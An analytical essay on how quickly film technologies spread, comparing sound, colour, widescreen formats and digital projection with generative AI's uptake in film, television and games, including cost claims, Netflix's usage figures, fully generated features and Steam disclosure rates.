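The best-known AI-made performer is Tilly Norwood, whom the London company Particle6 launched in autumn 2025. Her creator, the former actor Eline van der Velden, went through about 2,000 versions, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. Reuters' *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026) noted in July that nobody had yet cast her in a film. Particle6 itself is making *Misaligned*, which gives her her first leading role. Aki Ross also got plenty of publicity but no film role from another studio.

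*Misaligned* is supposed to have an entirely AI-made cast, with people working only behind the camera, according to IBTimes UK's *Tilly Norwood Interview Reveals 'Misaligned' Is an All-AI Cast Film* (2026). The film was still in development in September 2026. If Particle6 finishes it with convincing characters, it could meet Smith's harder target, though several years late. It could also violate his condition that a human actor drives the lead. Norwood's March 2026 music video met that condition, because van der Velden gave the performance behind it.

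The version of Norwood that gives interviews is a stronger challenge to Smith's first prediction, since nobody performs her answers. Edwards (2026), in *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies*, explains that this version is a 15-page prompt that runs on any major language model. At a conference in Lisbon, the system recognised the event from a logo behind Edwards and complimented van der Velden's hair, a line nobody had written. It also offered "a very good read of a person in their grave". Edwards found Norwood impressive but thought actors' jobs were safe for now.

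Van der Velden herself says that AI can support high-quality films only with "substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgment and time" (Cerrullo, 2026, in a repost of *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*). That could be tact towards a hostile industry, but making 2,000 versions of one character suggests that she means it.

### Does acting require consciousness?

Smith based his first prediction on the argument that acting requires actors. He adopted the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's view that consciousness and emotion are inseparable. He argued that actors use both, that nobody knows how to make a machine conscious, and that "it is impossible to simulate acting if we cannot understand consciousness and emotion".

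Smith said that nobody knew how to make a machine conscious, so nobody could say when it might happen. He did not say it was impossible. The actors' union makes a blunter version of the argument about Norwood. The New York Sun's *AI 'Actor' Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* quotes the union's statement that she has "no life experience to draw from, no emotion".

Engineers can build something that works without a theory of why it works, so the argument is weak where it assumes that making something requires understanding it. Smith himself gives the best example. A friend at Cambridge showed him a neural network that turned zebras in photographs into horses. Smith objected that the problem wasn't properly defined, since a computer has no idea what a horse is. His friend answered that nobody knew how the network did it. Smith told Carroll that he had always assumed he would understand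 each advance towards machine intelligence, and that this one showed he would not. Another network might similarly learn to produce a convincing look of grief without anyone explaining grief.

Audiences also see only the performance. Denis Diderot argued in the eighteenth century that the best actors feel nothing on stage and reproduce signs of emotion they have carefully observed. Many actors disagree. But if he was right about even some good actors, an actor can be convincing without feeling the emotion, and a system trained on millions of recorded performances has many examples of those signs to learn from.

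A defender of Smith could answer that a role is more than a series of expressions. An actor has to decide how a particular character would react to a confession of adultery, and keep such decisions consistent for two hours. This is hard, and no AI system has yet done it for a whole feature film, but it takes judgement and consistency, which a machine might achieve without being conscious. Smith's prediction has held for 24 years, though his argument gives little reason to expect it to hold for another 24. He seems partly to accept this. He told Carroll that he thinks he is a machine himself, so there must be some explanation of creativity, and that his doubts may come from wanting to keep something special for humanity.

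## Sound, colour and digital projection as comparison cases

The main changes in computer graphics all depended on the same computers becoming cheap, so they are a poor guide to how much adoption lags vary between technologies. Sound, colour and digital projection in cinema are useful comparisons. Gil and Lampe (2014), in *The Adoption of New Technologies*, report that Hollywood converted to sound in three years but took more than three decades to convert to colour. French cinemas replaced their film projectors with digital ones in about nine years.

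### Sound: a year's wait, then a rush

In August 1926 Warner Bros. showed *Don Juan*, a feature film with recorded music. Sound looked at least as hard to adopt as CGI. Studios had to soundproof their stages, and cinemas had to install amplifiers and loudspeakers. Rival systems recorded the sound on discs or on the film itself, so a cinema that chose the wrong one risked having nothing to play. The film-history chapter *Battle of the Giants* puts the price of an installation in February 1927 at $12,000.

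Five large film companies responded that same month by agreeing to wait a year and setting up a joint committee to test the rival systems. On 11 May 1928, Paramount and other leading studios signed contracts with ERPI, a subsidiary of the equipment maker Western Electric. In *The Coming of Sound*, the historian Douglas Gomery treats the signing as the key date, rather than the premiere of *The Jazz Singer* seven months earlier.

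| End of year | American cinemas with sound | Share of cinemas |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 12 | 0.1% |
| 1927 | 157 | 0.7% |
| 1928 | 4,046 | 19% |
| 1929 | 8,000 | 37% |
| 1930 | 13,206 | 61% |
| 1931 | 13,880 | 64% |

The 1928 total is partly an estimate, and the shares assume a constant 21,739 cinemas, the number in spring 1931.

By autumn 1930 Hollywood produced only talkies, according to Gomery, yet about four in ten cinemas still had no sound equipment. The three-year figure therefore applies to the studios, which could switch before the cinemas because they also supplied silent versions. *The New Entertainment Vitamin, 1928–1929* notes that most of the films making headlines as talkies were playing locally as silents.

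Small cinemas had less choice. They paid for their own equipment, and sound films cost about twice as much to rent. *Exhibition*, a chapter from the same book as *Battle of the Giants*, describes audiences near Battle Creek, Michigan, deserting their local cinemas and driving to towns where the cinemas had sound. In two weeks of March 1929, 313 American cinemas closed. Larger cinemas could recover some of the cost by dismissing their musicians. *The Birth of the Talkies* cites government figures showing that 9,885 cinema musicians, about half the total, lost their jobs in two years.

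Forecasts improved greatly once the studios had committed to sound. In February 1927 a Western Electric manager expected to sell about 200 cinema amplifiers a year, which was accurate for 1927 but far too low afterwards. Executives at its rival RCA Photophone later estimated that about 12,000 of the 20,000 cinemas in the United States and Canada would buy sound equipment, according to *Harvard business reports* (1930). They were not far off, as the American total alone reached 13,880 by the end of 1931.

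### Colour, which went backwards

The success of sound made people optimistic about colour. In 1930 a trade yearbook predicted that within months half of Hollywood's features would use colour in at least some scenes. Twenty years later only about 15% of Hollywood's films were in colour.

Colour required much less coordination than sound, since cinemas could show colour prints on the projectors they already had. But filming in colour was expensive. In 1932 Technicolor introduced its full-colour process, which used special cameras that exposed three negatives at once. Fortune put the extra cost at about $135,000 a feature, when many features cost between $200,000 and $250,000. Many studios preferred to spend the money on famous actors, whom they knew audiences would pay to see.

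Gil and Lampe studied data on 7,022 films from 1940 to 1959. Because they had data on each film, they could examine the use of colour by studio and genre as well as its annual share. They conclude that colour spread more slowly because studios differed in size and because colour suited some genres better than others.

Buscombe (1978) argues in *Sound and color* that early full-colour films were nearly all cartoons, musicals, westerns, costume romances, fantasies or comedies because film-makers associated colour with spectacle and thought it would distract from a realistic story. Buscombe doubts that colour was technically any harder than sound, which audiences accepted almost at once.

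Suppose, for illustration, that colour adds $200,000 to the revenue of a musical, $80,000 to that of a western and $20,000 to that of a crime drama. If filming in colour costs an extra $135,000, only the musical is worth making that way. If the extra cost falls to $50,000, the western is too. But a producer who doesn't know these figures may also try colour for the crime drama, lose $30,000 and return to black and white.

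Something like this seems to have happened in the 1950s. Eastman Kodak introduced a colour film that worked in ordinary cameras, and colour's share of Hollywood production rose to about 50% in 1955, according to *Technology and Spectacle*, another film-history chapter. Gil and Lampe put the peak at 58% and report that the share fell to 31% within three years. They attribute the fall to weak returns on the many colour films that the cheaper process had encouraged.

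Computer-animated features also lost their majority for two years after 2001, but there were so few films a year that this could easily have been chance. Hollywood's whole output included enough films that a fall of 27 percentage points there could not have been chance.

*Technology and Spectacle* also reports two explanations from the historian Gorham Kindem. Producers cut costs because attendance was falling, and from 1956 they expected to sell their films to television, which was still in black and white. These explanations are hard to separate from Gil and Lampe's, because falling attendance would also have made returns on colour films look weak. In all of them, producers had sensible reasons to abandon colour, although the technology had not become worse.

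An adoption curve would not have predicted the reversal. A logistic curve through 15% in 1950 and 50% in 1955 has k = 0.35, and predicts 74% in 1958 and 90% in 1961. The share in 1958 was about 31%, and colour did not pass 90% until around 1970. By then colour television had spread and, as Buscombe points out, this reduced the resale value of black-and-white films, so the television market that had discouraged colour in 1956 now made it almost compulsory.

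### Three ways to sell a bigger picture

Hollywood also tried several new formats in the early 1950s to compete with television. *Technology and Spectacle* describes three that reached cinemas within a year of one another, which makes them a good test of what helps a technology spread.

3-D was cheap to try and gave audiences an obvious novelty. *Bwana Devil* was a hit in November 1952, and by March 1953 *American Cinematographer* was announcing that all Hollywood was shooting in 3-D. In December the same magazine asked whether 3-D was dead. Audiences disliked the glasses and the dim, shaky pictures, and studio heads had lost interest by early 1954. Manufacturers had improved the glasses and projection systems by then, but it was too late.

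Cinerama filled a huge curved screen using three projectors. Audiences loved it, but converting a cinema cost between $75,000 and $140,000, and about half of ticket revenue went to operating expenses. In 1959 only 22 cinemas in the world had it.

CinemaScope offered a similar wide picture using lenses that fitted existing cameras and projectors. Twentieth Century-Fox knew that cinemas would not buy new equipment for one or two films, so in February 1953 it announced that all its films would use the format. By 23 March, six months before the first CinemaScope film opened, more than 1,200 cinemas had agreed to install it. Fox also wanted every cinema to buy stereo sound, but it dropped this demand in 1954 after owners objected.

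Cinerama and CinemaScope offered much the same benefit to the same audiences, so the difference in their spread is good evidence that the cost of conversion matters. Fox's promise probably also mattered, because it removed the risk that a cinema would buy the lenses and have nothing to show with them.

### Who buys the first digital projector?

Digital projection posed the same problem but had no obvious leader. A cinema has little use for a digital projector if distributors supply only 35 mm film, and distributors have little reason to supply digital copies if few cinemas can show them. Caoui (2022), in *Estimating the Costs of Standardization*, measured how much this delayed French cinemas' switch to digital between 2005 and 2013.

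Distributors stood to gain most from digital projection. A film print cost them between $1,500 and $2,500, compared with about $50 for a reusable hard drive plus a few hundred dollars for encryption, transport and storage. Cinemas saved on projectionists but had to buy the projectors, which cost €88,000 each in 2005 and €40,000 by 2012. The two sides therefore agreed that distributors would pay a fee for each digital film they supplied. Together, these fees typically covered half the cost of the hardware. France made the fee compulsory in 2010.

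Caoui's model divides time into half-years. In each one, a cinema decides how many more screens to convert, *a*, and earns

operating profit − a × (p + ε)

where p is the current cost of converting a screen and ε is an adjustment to that cost that only the cinema knows. Operating profit depends on how many digital screens the cinema has and on h, the share of films available digitally. If h is 0.4, a five-screen cinema earns less from converting its third screen than from its first two. Distributors respond to the number of digital screens. Caoui approximates their response as

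h = (digital share of French screens)^0.52 × (digital share of American releases)^0.21

If every American release is digital, equipping a quarter of French screens is enough to make about half of all films available digitally. Each cinema that converts therefore makes conversion more attractive to the others without being paid for it, which economists call a network externality.

Caoui took the dates when 399 cinemas with at least four screens converted to digital projection, and estimated the profits that would make those dates sensible choices. The estimated profit averaged €4,928 per digital screen every six months. This is plausible, because a projectionist earned at least €9,000 over the same period and cinemas still had to pay somebody less skilled after converting.

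Even so, a cinema could have good reason to wait. Suppose conversion costs €84,000 now and €83,000 in six months. Caoui's discount rate of 5% per half-year makes the later payment worth €78,850 today, so waiting saves €5,150, slightly more than the profit the cinema gives up. Waiting for prices to fall is efficient, so Caoui wanted to measure only the extra delay, known as excess inertia, that arises because nobody wants to go first.

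To do this, Caoui simulated two alternative histories. In one, a planner chooses when cinemas convert so as to maximise their combined profit, while distributors respond as before. In the other, distributors release every film digitally from 2005. The cinemas' total profit from going digital is €76 million in the baseline simulation, €82 million with the planner and €91 million with full digital distribution. **Excess inertia therefore cut this profit by 16% compared with full digital distribution, and network externalities between cinemas explain 41% of that loss.** Caoui attributes the rest to distributors, mainly to their failure to coordinate.

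The delay was greatest at the start. Compared with the two alternatives, the market took 0.8 to 3 years longer to reach 10% adoption, but only 0.3 to 0.5 years longer to reach 90%. An observer in the early years could easily have mistaken a coordination problem for a lack of interest.

Faster adoption was not always better. A 25% subsidy would have raised the industry's net profit by about 8%, but a 75% subsidy would have lowered it by 21%, because cinemas would have bought too many projectors while they were still expensive. Requiring distributors to release films digitally would have worked better than either subsidy.

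The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In an earlier draft with the same title, Caoui (2019) estimated the loss at 19% and the share due to externalities at 29%. The model also leaves out cinemas with fewer than four screens, many of which received government subsidies. But both versions attribute more of the loss to distributors than to cinemas.

### Which features predicted speed?

| | Sound | Colour | Digital projection | CGI in live-action film |
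|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must pay** | Studios and cinemas | Studios | Cinemas and distributors | Studios and effects companies |
| **Who must coordinate** | Studios, cinemas and equipment makers | Almost nobody | Distributors and cinemas | Mainly the companies working on one film |
| **Is partial adoption possible?** | Briefly, with silent versions | Yes, film by film | Yes, screen by screen | Yes, shot by shot |
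| **How visible is the benefit?** | Obvious | Obvious, but valued more in some genres | Barely visible | Varies from shot to shot |
| **Time taken** | 3 years | Over 30 years | About 9 years | About 21 years |

The times are measured from different kinds of event. The figure for CGI is measured from its first paid use in 1976. Measuring from *Jurassic Park* instead gives about four years, close to the figure for sound, which also leaves out years of earlier experiments. Colour spread slowly on any reasonable count, since even Kodak's cheaper film took almost 20 years to displace black and white.

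Colour needed the least coordination of the three technologies but took the longest to spread, so the need for coordination did not predict slow adoption. A technology that relies on shared equipment is hard to introduce, but once most of the industry has switched, the remaining companies find it hard to refuse. American cinemas eventually ran out of new silent films, and French cinemas dismissed their projectionists when they converted to digital. Colour, by contrast, was easy to try and just as easy to give up, because a producer could choose it for one film and black and white for the next.

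Visibility was also a poor predictor of how well a technology would spread. Audiences could hardly tell digital projection from film, yet digital spread much faster than colour because it saved money on every screening. 3-D was obvious to audiences but collapsed within 18 months.

Buscombe discusses a more general list by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who thought the speed of diffusion depends on four things: how large an innovation's economic advantage is, how uncertain that advantage is at first, how much a firm must commit to try the innovation, and how quickly the uncertainty falls. The last seems most useful here. Producers learned within months that audiences wanted sound in almost any film, but they could learn little from a successful colour musical about whether audiences wanted colour in a crime drama. Mansfield also found that large firms usually innovate faster, but Warner Bros.,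 then a fairly small studio, led the way with sound.

All this is easy to say once the outcomes are known, and four cases can support many different explanations. Suppose two of the four technologies share some feature that has no effect on speed. There are six ways to choose two technologies from four, and two of those ways pick out either the two fastest or the two slowest. A useless feature therefore has a one-in-three chance of looking like a perfect predictor. If we test four independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one looks perfect is

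1 − (2/3)⁴ = 80%

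## The spread of generative AI in film, television and games

By December 2026 generative AI had clearly passed the first two milestones, a demonstration and a first paid use. It had passed the third, a first complete work, only if a small release counts. Nobody has shown that it had reached majority use by then.

| Milestone | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Research prototypes, then Meta's Make-A-Video | About 2017, then September 2022 |
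| First paid use | Opening titles of *Secret Invasion* | June 2023 |
| First complete work | *DreadClub* if any release counts, *Gods Don't Give Gifts* if it must be in ordinary cinemas | July 2024 or December 2026 |
| Majority use | About a third of new games on Steam disclose AI content | Not reached |

These dates depend on what counts as using AI. A producer who asks a chatbot for research has used it, and so has a company that generates every frame of a film. Statistics on any use at all are the easiest to find, but they are also the hardest to interpret because they group such different uses together.

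### From blurred clips to a title sequence

By about 2017, researchers' programs could turn a sentence into a tiny, blurred video. The first demonstrations that film-makers noticed came in autumn 2022, when Meta showed Make-A-Video and Google showed Imagen Video within a week of each other. Both made silent clips a few seconds long. Measuring from the earlier prototypes adds about five years to any lag, so an analyst has as much freedom in choosing a starting date here as with CGI.

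Paid use followed within a year, when Marvel used AI in the opening titles of its 2023 television series *Secret Invasion*. The Information described this as a signal that AI had reached Hollywood. The slightly melted look of the pictures suited a series about shape-shifting aliens. Film-makers in the 1970s had dealt with the artificial look of early CGI in a similar way, by using it to show computer screens.

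Generated pictures took longer to pass as ordinary footage. In 2025 Netflix released *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science-fiction series with an AI-assisted effects sequence. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said the crew finished it ten times faster than they could have with conventional methods.

### Netflix's 300 titles

In July 2026 Netflix told shareholders that roughly 300 of its titles had used generative AI so far that year. *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) reports that most of the work was in post-production, though some began as early as concept art. Netflix named only three productions, all live-action, and said they had used AI for larger crowds, historical battles and establishing shots.

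This is the largest figure any film or television company has published, but it says little about what viewers saw. Suppose a film has a crew of 620, the average for successful Hollywood films in 2016, and each person has only a 1% chance of using generative AI on it. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99⁶²⁰ = 99.8%

Almost any large production would therefore count as a user even if AI made no difference to it. Netflix probably applied a stricter test, since it refers to "workflows", but it did not publish its test. It also did not say how many titles it had in production, so we can't calculate what share of them the 300 represent.

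The figures for single productions are more useful. Sarandos said that the documentary series *The American Experiment* contains 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", made in half the time and at half the cost of other available methods. He also said that many productions would otherwise have left such shots out. If so, AI increased Netflix's spending on those shots, since it would otherwise have spent nothing on them. Cheaper CGI had much the same effect on budgets.

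Netflix has also spent heavily on its own tools. In March 2026 it bought InterPositive, which makes software to help film crews with post-production and was co-founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck. Netflix paid $587 million, according to eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), for a company with fewer than 20 employees. Netflix evidently expects to use AI for much more than a few crowd scenes.

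Nearly all this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Academic work doesn't yet make up for this. A University of Auckland study of AI in visual effects, for example, analysed news articles from early 2025, so it is better evidence of press coverage than of what effects artists were doing.

### Real actors in generated places

The most ambitious commercial films so far have combined human actors with AI-generated settings. The clearest success is *Young Washington* (2026), a historical drama featuring Ben Kingsley. Director and producer Jon Erwin's company developed its method with Luma, which makes video models. The crew films the actors without a green screen or motion-capture suits, and AI then adds a realistic setting around them.

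The new background can be ready minutes after a take, so the director can see roughly how the shot will look and reshoot it if necessary. This removes one of the main drawbacks of the LED stage built for *The Mandalorian*, where artists had to finish the landscape before filming. By late July, *Young Washington* had grossed more than $40 million, twice its production budget according to eNCA. The film may not have been very profitable, because the distributor had to share that money with cinemas and pay for marketing. But its gross shows that a large audience will pay for a film with generated settings.

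Doug Liman's *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi* took a similar approach much further. Its producers call it the first fully generated feature of studio quality, which is misleading because Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot and the other actors appear in their own filmed performances. TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie* describes the set, a former car showroom in London with grey walls, flat overhead lighting and a few stairs and platforms. The actors finished in 20 days. Liman then began 30 weeks of post-production, in which AI artists were to add the locations and the lighting.

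Much of the design work was still conventional. The production designer, Oliver Scholl, began with drawings and 3D models months before the shoot, and his team fed those pictures into the AI instead of describing a room in words. The cinematographer lit virtual versions of the sets in advance.

Established directors have begun to use generated shots in smaller amounts. Steven Soderbergh put about ten minutes of them in a documentary about John Lennon. Фильм Про's *Голливуд перестаёт бояться ИИ*, an October 2026 article relaying a Variety feature, reports that he thinks they improved the film. He also suspects that nobody would have argued about the same shots if he had spent $2.5 million and two years making them with ordinary effects.

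### How much the Bitcoin film saved

Producer Ryan Kavanaugh told TheWrap in spring 2026 that *Bitcoin* would have cost over $300 million without AI. By October, in the Variety interview relayed by Фильм Про, his estimate was $200 million. The actual budget was $70 million in both accounts, so the claimed saving is either 77% or 65%.

The higher figure met with immediate disbelief. TheWrap's *Doug Liman’s AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood* points out that *Jurassic World: Rebirth* cost $180 million, including its dinosaur effects. Kavanaugh attributes the higher figure to the script's roughly 200 locations, from Antarctica to Las Vegas. But a conventional producer would have cut some locations, built others in a studio and used CGI for the rest, so AI should be compared with that cheaper version.

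The breakdown is puzzling too. Kavanaugh says the costs of the crew, equipment, locations and similar items fell from $130 million to $35 million. Everything else must then have fallen from $70 million to $35 million. That remainder is mostly pay for the stars, director, writer and producers, and it isn't clear why AI would halve it. Kavanaugh also told TheWrap that the cast and crew received what they would have earned on a shoot of normal length. If so, most of the saving can't have come from wages for shooting days. He declined to break down the $70 million, so the $200 million is best treated as a producer's estimate.

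Others claim even larger savings. In Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026), an interviewee says that AI could make it possible to produce five films for the usual cost of one. According to Particle.news' *Roger Avary Unveils Three AI-Driven Films*, the director Roger Avary says that effects which used to cost about $1 million a minute now cost $5,000. The start-up Higgsfield AI claims that its film *Hell Grind* cost under $500,000 but would have cost $50 million without AI.

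| Claim | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 17 minutes of a documentary series | Not given | Half the cost | 50% |
| *Bitcoin*, October estimate | $200 million | $70 million | 65% |
| *Bitcoin*, spring estimate | Over $300 million | $70 million | 77% |
| Axios interviewee, cost per film | 1 film's budget | 1/5 of it | 80% |
| *Hell Grind* | $50 million | Under $0.5 million | 99% |
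| Avary, a minute of effects | $1 million | $5,000 | 99.5% |

The smallest of these savings, Netflix's, is probably the most reliable, because Netflix regularly buys conventional effects, knows their price, and was describing finished work. Higgsfield and Avary compare their costs with those of conventional versions that nobody tried to make, and Avary says that calling his projects AI-driven helped him find investors.

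Higgsfield's next film provides a partial check on Avary's figure. *The Cully Hill Boys* runs for 110 minutes and cost $2 million, half of which went on AI tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for computing (Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026)). The tokens alone cost about $9,100 a minute, excluding labor, which is nearly twice Avary's figure. That is still only about $150 a second, compared with $3,000 a second for the CGI in *The Last Starfighter* in 1984, when a dollar was worth roughly three times as much.

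### The first fully generated feature

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in one Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) calls it the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature. The film is a series of stories about a declining future Earth. Its director, Zack London, became known for the AI-made science-fiction clips on his YouTube channel, Gossip Goblin.

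Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reports that about 31 people worked on the film, putting in 60-hour weeks for a year. People also performed the voices and music, but this should not disqualify it as a fully AI-generated film, because *Toy Story* also had human voices and music and is still considered fully computer-animated. The musician Grimes makes a brief physical appearance. If the film shows real footage of her, the claim that AI generated "every image" is slightly exaggerated.

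At least four fully generated features came earlier:

| Film | Date | Makers' figures | First showing or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict* | July 2024 | 1 person, 6 months, $405 | Small independent release |
| *Hell Grind* | May 2026 | 15 people, 14 days, under $500,000 | Film market at Cannes |
| *Dreams of Violets* | June 2026 | Made by two brothers new to film-making | Tribeca Festival |
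| *The Cully Hill Boys* | August 2026 | 4 weeks, $2 million | Announced by its producer |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | December 2026 | About 31 people, 1 year | One cinema, with a wide release due on 22 January 2027 |

According to Hooroo Jackson's *DreadClub* page, AI made all of the film's sound, music, pictures and performances, which is a stricter standard than London's film meets. If selling a feature to anyone is enough, the milestone was reached in July 2024 or possibly earlier. It seems more sensible to require a release that competes with ordinary films, since *Toy Story* played in cinemas across America. By that test, *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is the leading candidate, but it will not fully qualify until its wide release.

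Reviewers found the earlier films easy to recognise as AI. JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* singles out the characters' eyes in *Hell Grind*, though the reviewer admits he might have been fooled at first glance. World of Reel thought the opening looked more like a tech demo than a film. Semafor liked the script of *The Cully Hill Boys*, which a human screenwriter wrote, but noticed a man who reacts far too calmly to a violent beating. *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026) reports mixed first reactions to that film.

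Budgets in the table rose, even though people promote the technology as cheap. The 2024 film cost $405, and Higgsfield's budget grew at least fourfold between its spring and summer releases. London's team took a year, whereas Higgsfield's had taken weeks. Filmmakers who wanted better films apparently used the savings for more attempts and more people, much as Pixar's artists did with faster computers.

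### Use by game developers

Games have better statistics. The Game Developers Conference's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) surveyed over 2,300 people, and TechSpot reports that 36% of them used generative AI tools at work. The figure was 30% at game studios but 58% at publishers and at support and marketing companies. 80 Level reports that 47% of senior managers used the tools, compared with 29% of lower-level staff.

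The same survey found 31% using AI in 2024, according to Ziva, which sells AI tools for game development. A logistic curve through 31% in 2024 and 36% two years later has k = 0.11 and takes about 39 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

Steam's store pages show a much faster change. Valve, which owns Steam, requires developers to disclose AI-generated content on a game's page. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz finds that about 7% of new games carried a disclosure in February 2024 and roughly a third did by mid-2026. These shares give k = 0.81 and a 10-to-90 time of five and a half years.

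Counts for 2026 vary, but not enough to close the gap. The Executive Brief's *120 of 338 new Steam games (June 9-14) listed AI content* cites a PC Gamer tally in which 36% of new games listed AI content. At that month's Steam Next Fest, a showcase of demos for upcoming games, the share was 19.5% (1,704 of 8,700 titles), according to Çelebi's *Steam Next Fest sees one in five demos labeled for generative AI* (2026).

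Games are adopting AI seven times faster than the people who make them, mostly because newcomers are making the AI games. By fragwyz's count, monthly releases without an AI notice rose from about 1,030 to 1,320, while those with one rose from about 13 to 530, so AI games account for nearly two-thirds of the growth. Somebody who releases a first game alone, with generated pictures, adds to Steam's total but is unlikely to fill in a conference survey. Many Steam releases also have hardly any players, so the third of new games that use AI certainly don't make up a third of the games people play.

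The notices also miss some uses of AI. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* says developers do not have to disclose AI tools that only make their work more efficient, such as those that help with programming, but must disclose content that players see or hear. Hitmarker's *Valve has relaxed its rules for disclosing generative AI use* says most Japanese studios use generative AI, and so do large companies such as EA and Krafton. Some companies allow it only for concept art, while Activision has sold games containing generated content.

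Developers' opinions of generative AI have worsened as its use has grown. The share of surveyed developers who think it is bad for the industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% and then 52%, and only 7% now think it is good. One respondent would rather leave the industry than use it. Another compared the reaction to the "moral panic" over early computer graphics in films. That comparison is doubtful, at least for animation, because the artists who feared for their jobs were often right.

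Players also see a great deal of AI-made imagery that no store page mentions. Nvidia's DLSS software lets a graphics card render a small picture, which a neural network then enlarges and sharpens. Recent versions can also insert up to three generated frames after each rendered one. If the card renders a quarter of the pixels in one frame out of every four, it has rendered

1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

of what the player sees, and the network has produced the other 94%. These networks meet a literal definition of generative AI, but the game's own 3D scene decides what is in the picture, and the network has little freedom to invent anything. Counting DLSS would put generative AI on millions of home computers years before most people had heard the term. It seems better to count it separately, as a way of rendering.

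### The last 30% of a shot

Fine control remains the main technical obstacle in film. Mohsen Mousavi of Eyeline, Netflix's effects company, estimates that generative models can do 60% to 70% of the work on a shot, according to Фильм Про's *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*. Artists do the rest, which includes keeping faces stable from frame to frame, raising the resolution and getting exactly what the director asked for.

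His estimate implies a limit on how much time AI can save. If the model's share of the work took no time and the artists' share took as long as before, a shot would take 30% to 40% of the usual time, so the crew would work 2.5 to 3.3 times faster. This fits well with Netflix's claim of half the time for *The American Experiment*. A tenfold speedup, as claimed for *The Eternaut*, would require the model to do at least 90% of the work, which may be possible for a single well-chosen sequence.

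Simply asking the model again doesn't solve the problem. If a director needs m details to be right and each comes out right with probability q, independently of the others, the average number of attempts is

1/qᵐ

With q = 0.8, a shot takes about three attempts if it has five important details, nine if it has ten, and 87 if it has 20. The details in a real shot are not independent, and artists can often repair a good attempt instead of starting again. Still, the formula may explain why a text prompt works well for a distant crowd and badly for a close-up in the middle of a conversation.

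Film-makers therefore give the model more than words, such as Scholl's designs for *Bitcoin* or the footage of actors in *Young Washington*. Eyeline combined real footage, conventional CGI and generated material to create the stadium crowds in *Brasil 70*, a drama about the 1970 World Cup. Mousavi said that traditional methods would have been very hard to fit into the budget.

Water is still difficult for generative models. The waves they produce are unpredictable, and effects artists often want water to behave in ways that real water never would. Eyeline is trying to let artists set the water's thickness, speed and foam at chosen moments, the kind of control CGI artists already have.

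### Copyright, contracts and prizes

A studio's main asset is the exclusive right to sell its films, and AI puts that right in doubt. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give a person enough control to count as the author of the result. A film made with human performances, drawings and editing still contains much that copyright can protect, but a rival might be free to copy a character generated from a prompt alone. Studios also object to how developers train the models. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in 2025, and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large studios, condemned the video model Seedance 2.0 and its parent company in 2026.

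This may help explain why Disney, Universal, Paramount, Sony and Warner Bros. were all still officially on the sidelines in July 2026. Smaller companies have moved faster. Lionsgate took a stake in Runway, which makes video models, and Google invested in the independent studio A24. Such partnerships do not always last, however. OpenAI had been preparing to work with Disney, but closed its video app Sora in 2026.

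Union contracts restrict some uses of AI more than others. Under the agreements that ended the 2023 strikes, studios must get an actor's consent before making a digital copy of them, and cannot credit AI as a writer. Producers are much freer to generate a street or a battlefield, which is roughly where film-makers have used AI most. AI was again a critical part of the actors' negotiations in early 2026, according to Axios, and Fortune reports that their union, SAG-AFTRA, approved a new four-year contract in June.

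Crew members have less protection, since AI threatens the amount of work they get more than their likenesses. Kavanaugh insists that *Bitcoin* was "a function of cutting time", not jobs. But most crew members are paid by the day. If a 60-day shoot shrinks to 20 days, the same 100 people do 2,000 days of work instead of 6,000. *Bitcoin*'s crew reportedly received full pay anyway, but a producer is less likely to offer that on later films of this kind. TheWrap expects set builders, drivers and camera crews to lose the most. The film also created work for AI artists, 55 of them according to the spring report and 150 according to the October one.

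In 2026 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, excluded AI performers and AI-written scripts from its prizes. In November it ruled that *Gods Don't Give Gifts* could not compete as an animated feature, because the Academy's rules define animation as a human craft. The producer, Edward Saatchi, is presenting the film to cinemas as animation anyway. The Cannes festival has also been strict about AI productions, and the Writers Guild of America ended its long sponsorship of the Urbanworld festival after the festival agreed to accept films made with AI.

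Prizes matter much more to a prestigious drama than to a comedy about rappers, so the rules probably encourage film-makers to use AI for part of their work more than they slow its spread overall. Some of Hollywood's leading figures want to make that distinction official. Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, describes a group convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy that proposed a separate category for generative work under close human control.

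### What audiences have accepted

Audiences have objected most loudly when AI was the main thing they knew about a film. In February 2026, the AI short film *Thanksgiving Day* was due to play before features across America as a festival prize. When the plan leaked, people were angry at the cinema chain AMC, and the run was cancelled, according to PetaPixel's *AI Film is Pulled From Theaters Following Backlash* (2026). AMC said another company had chosen the film.

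Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, reports heavy resistance to AI-generated films among younger viewers. Yet London's clips have over a billion views, and *Young Washington* sold over $40 million of tickets. These figures are weak evidence that viewers accept AI-generated films, because the clips are free and many people who saw *Young Washington* may not have known how it was made. The January release of London's film should be a better test, since its audience will be paying for a film they know is AI-generated.

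Disney avoided the same question in 1990 by hiding its use of computers to colour drawings. A studio would find that harder now because crew members post about their work online and viewers look for mistakes. London has chosen to be open about AI, although he complains that the subject "sucks all the air out of the room".

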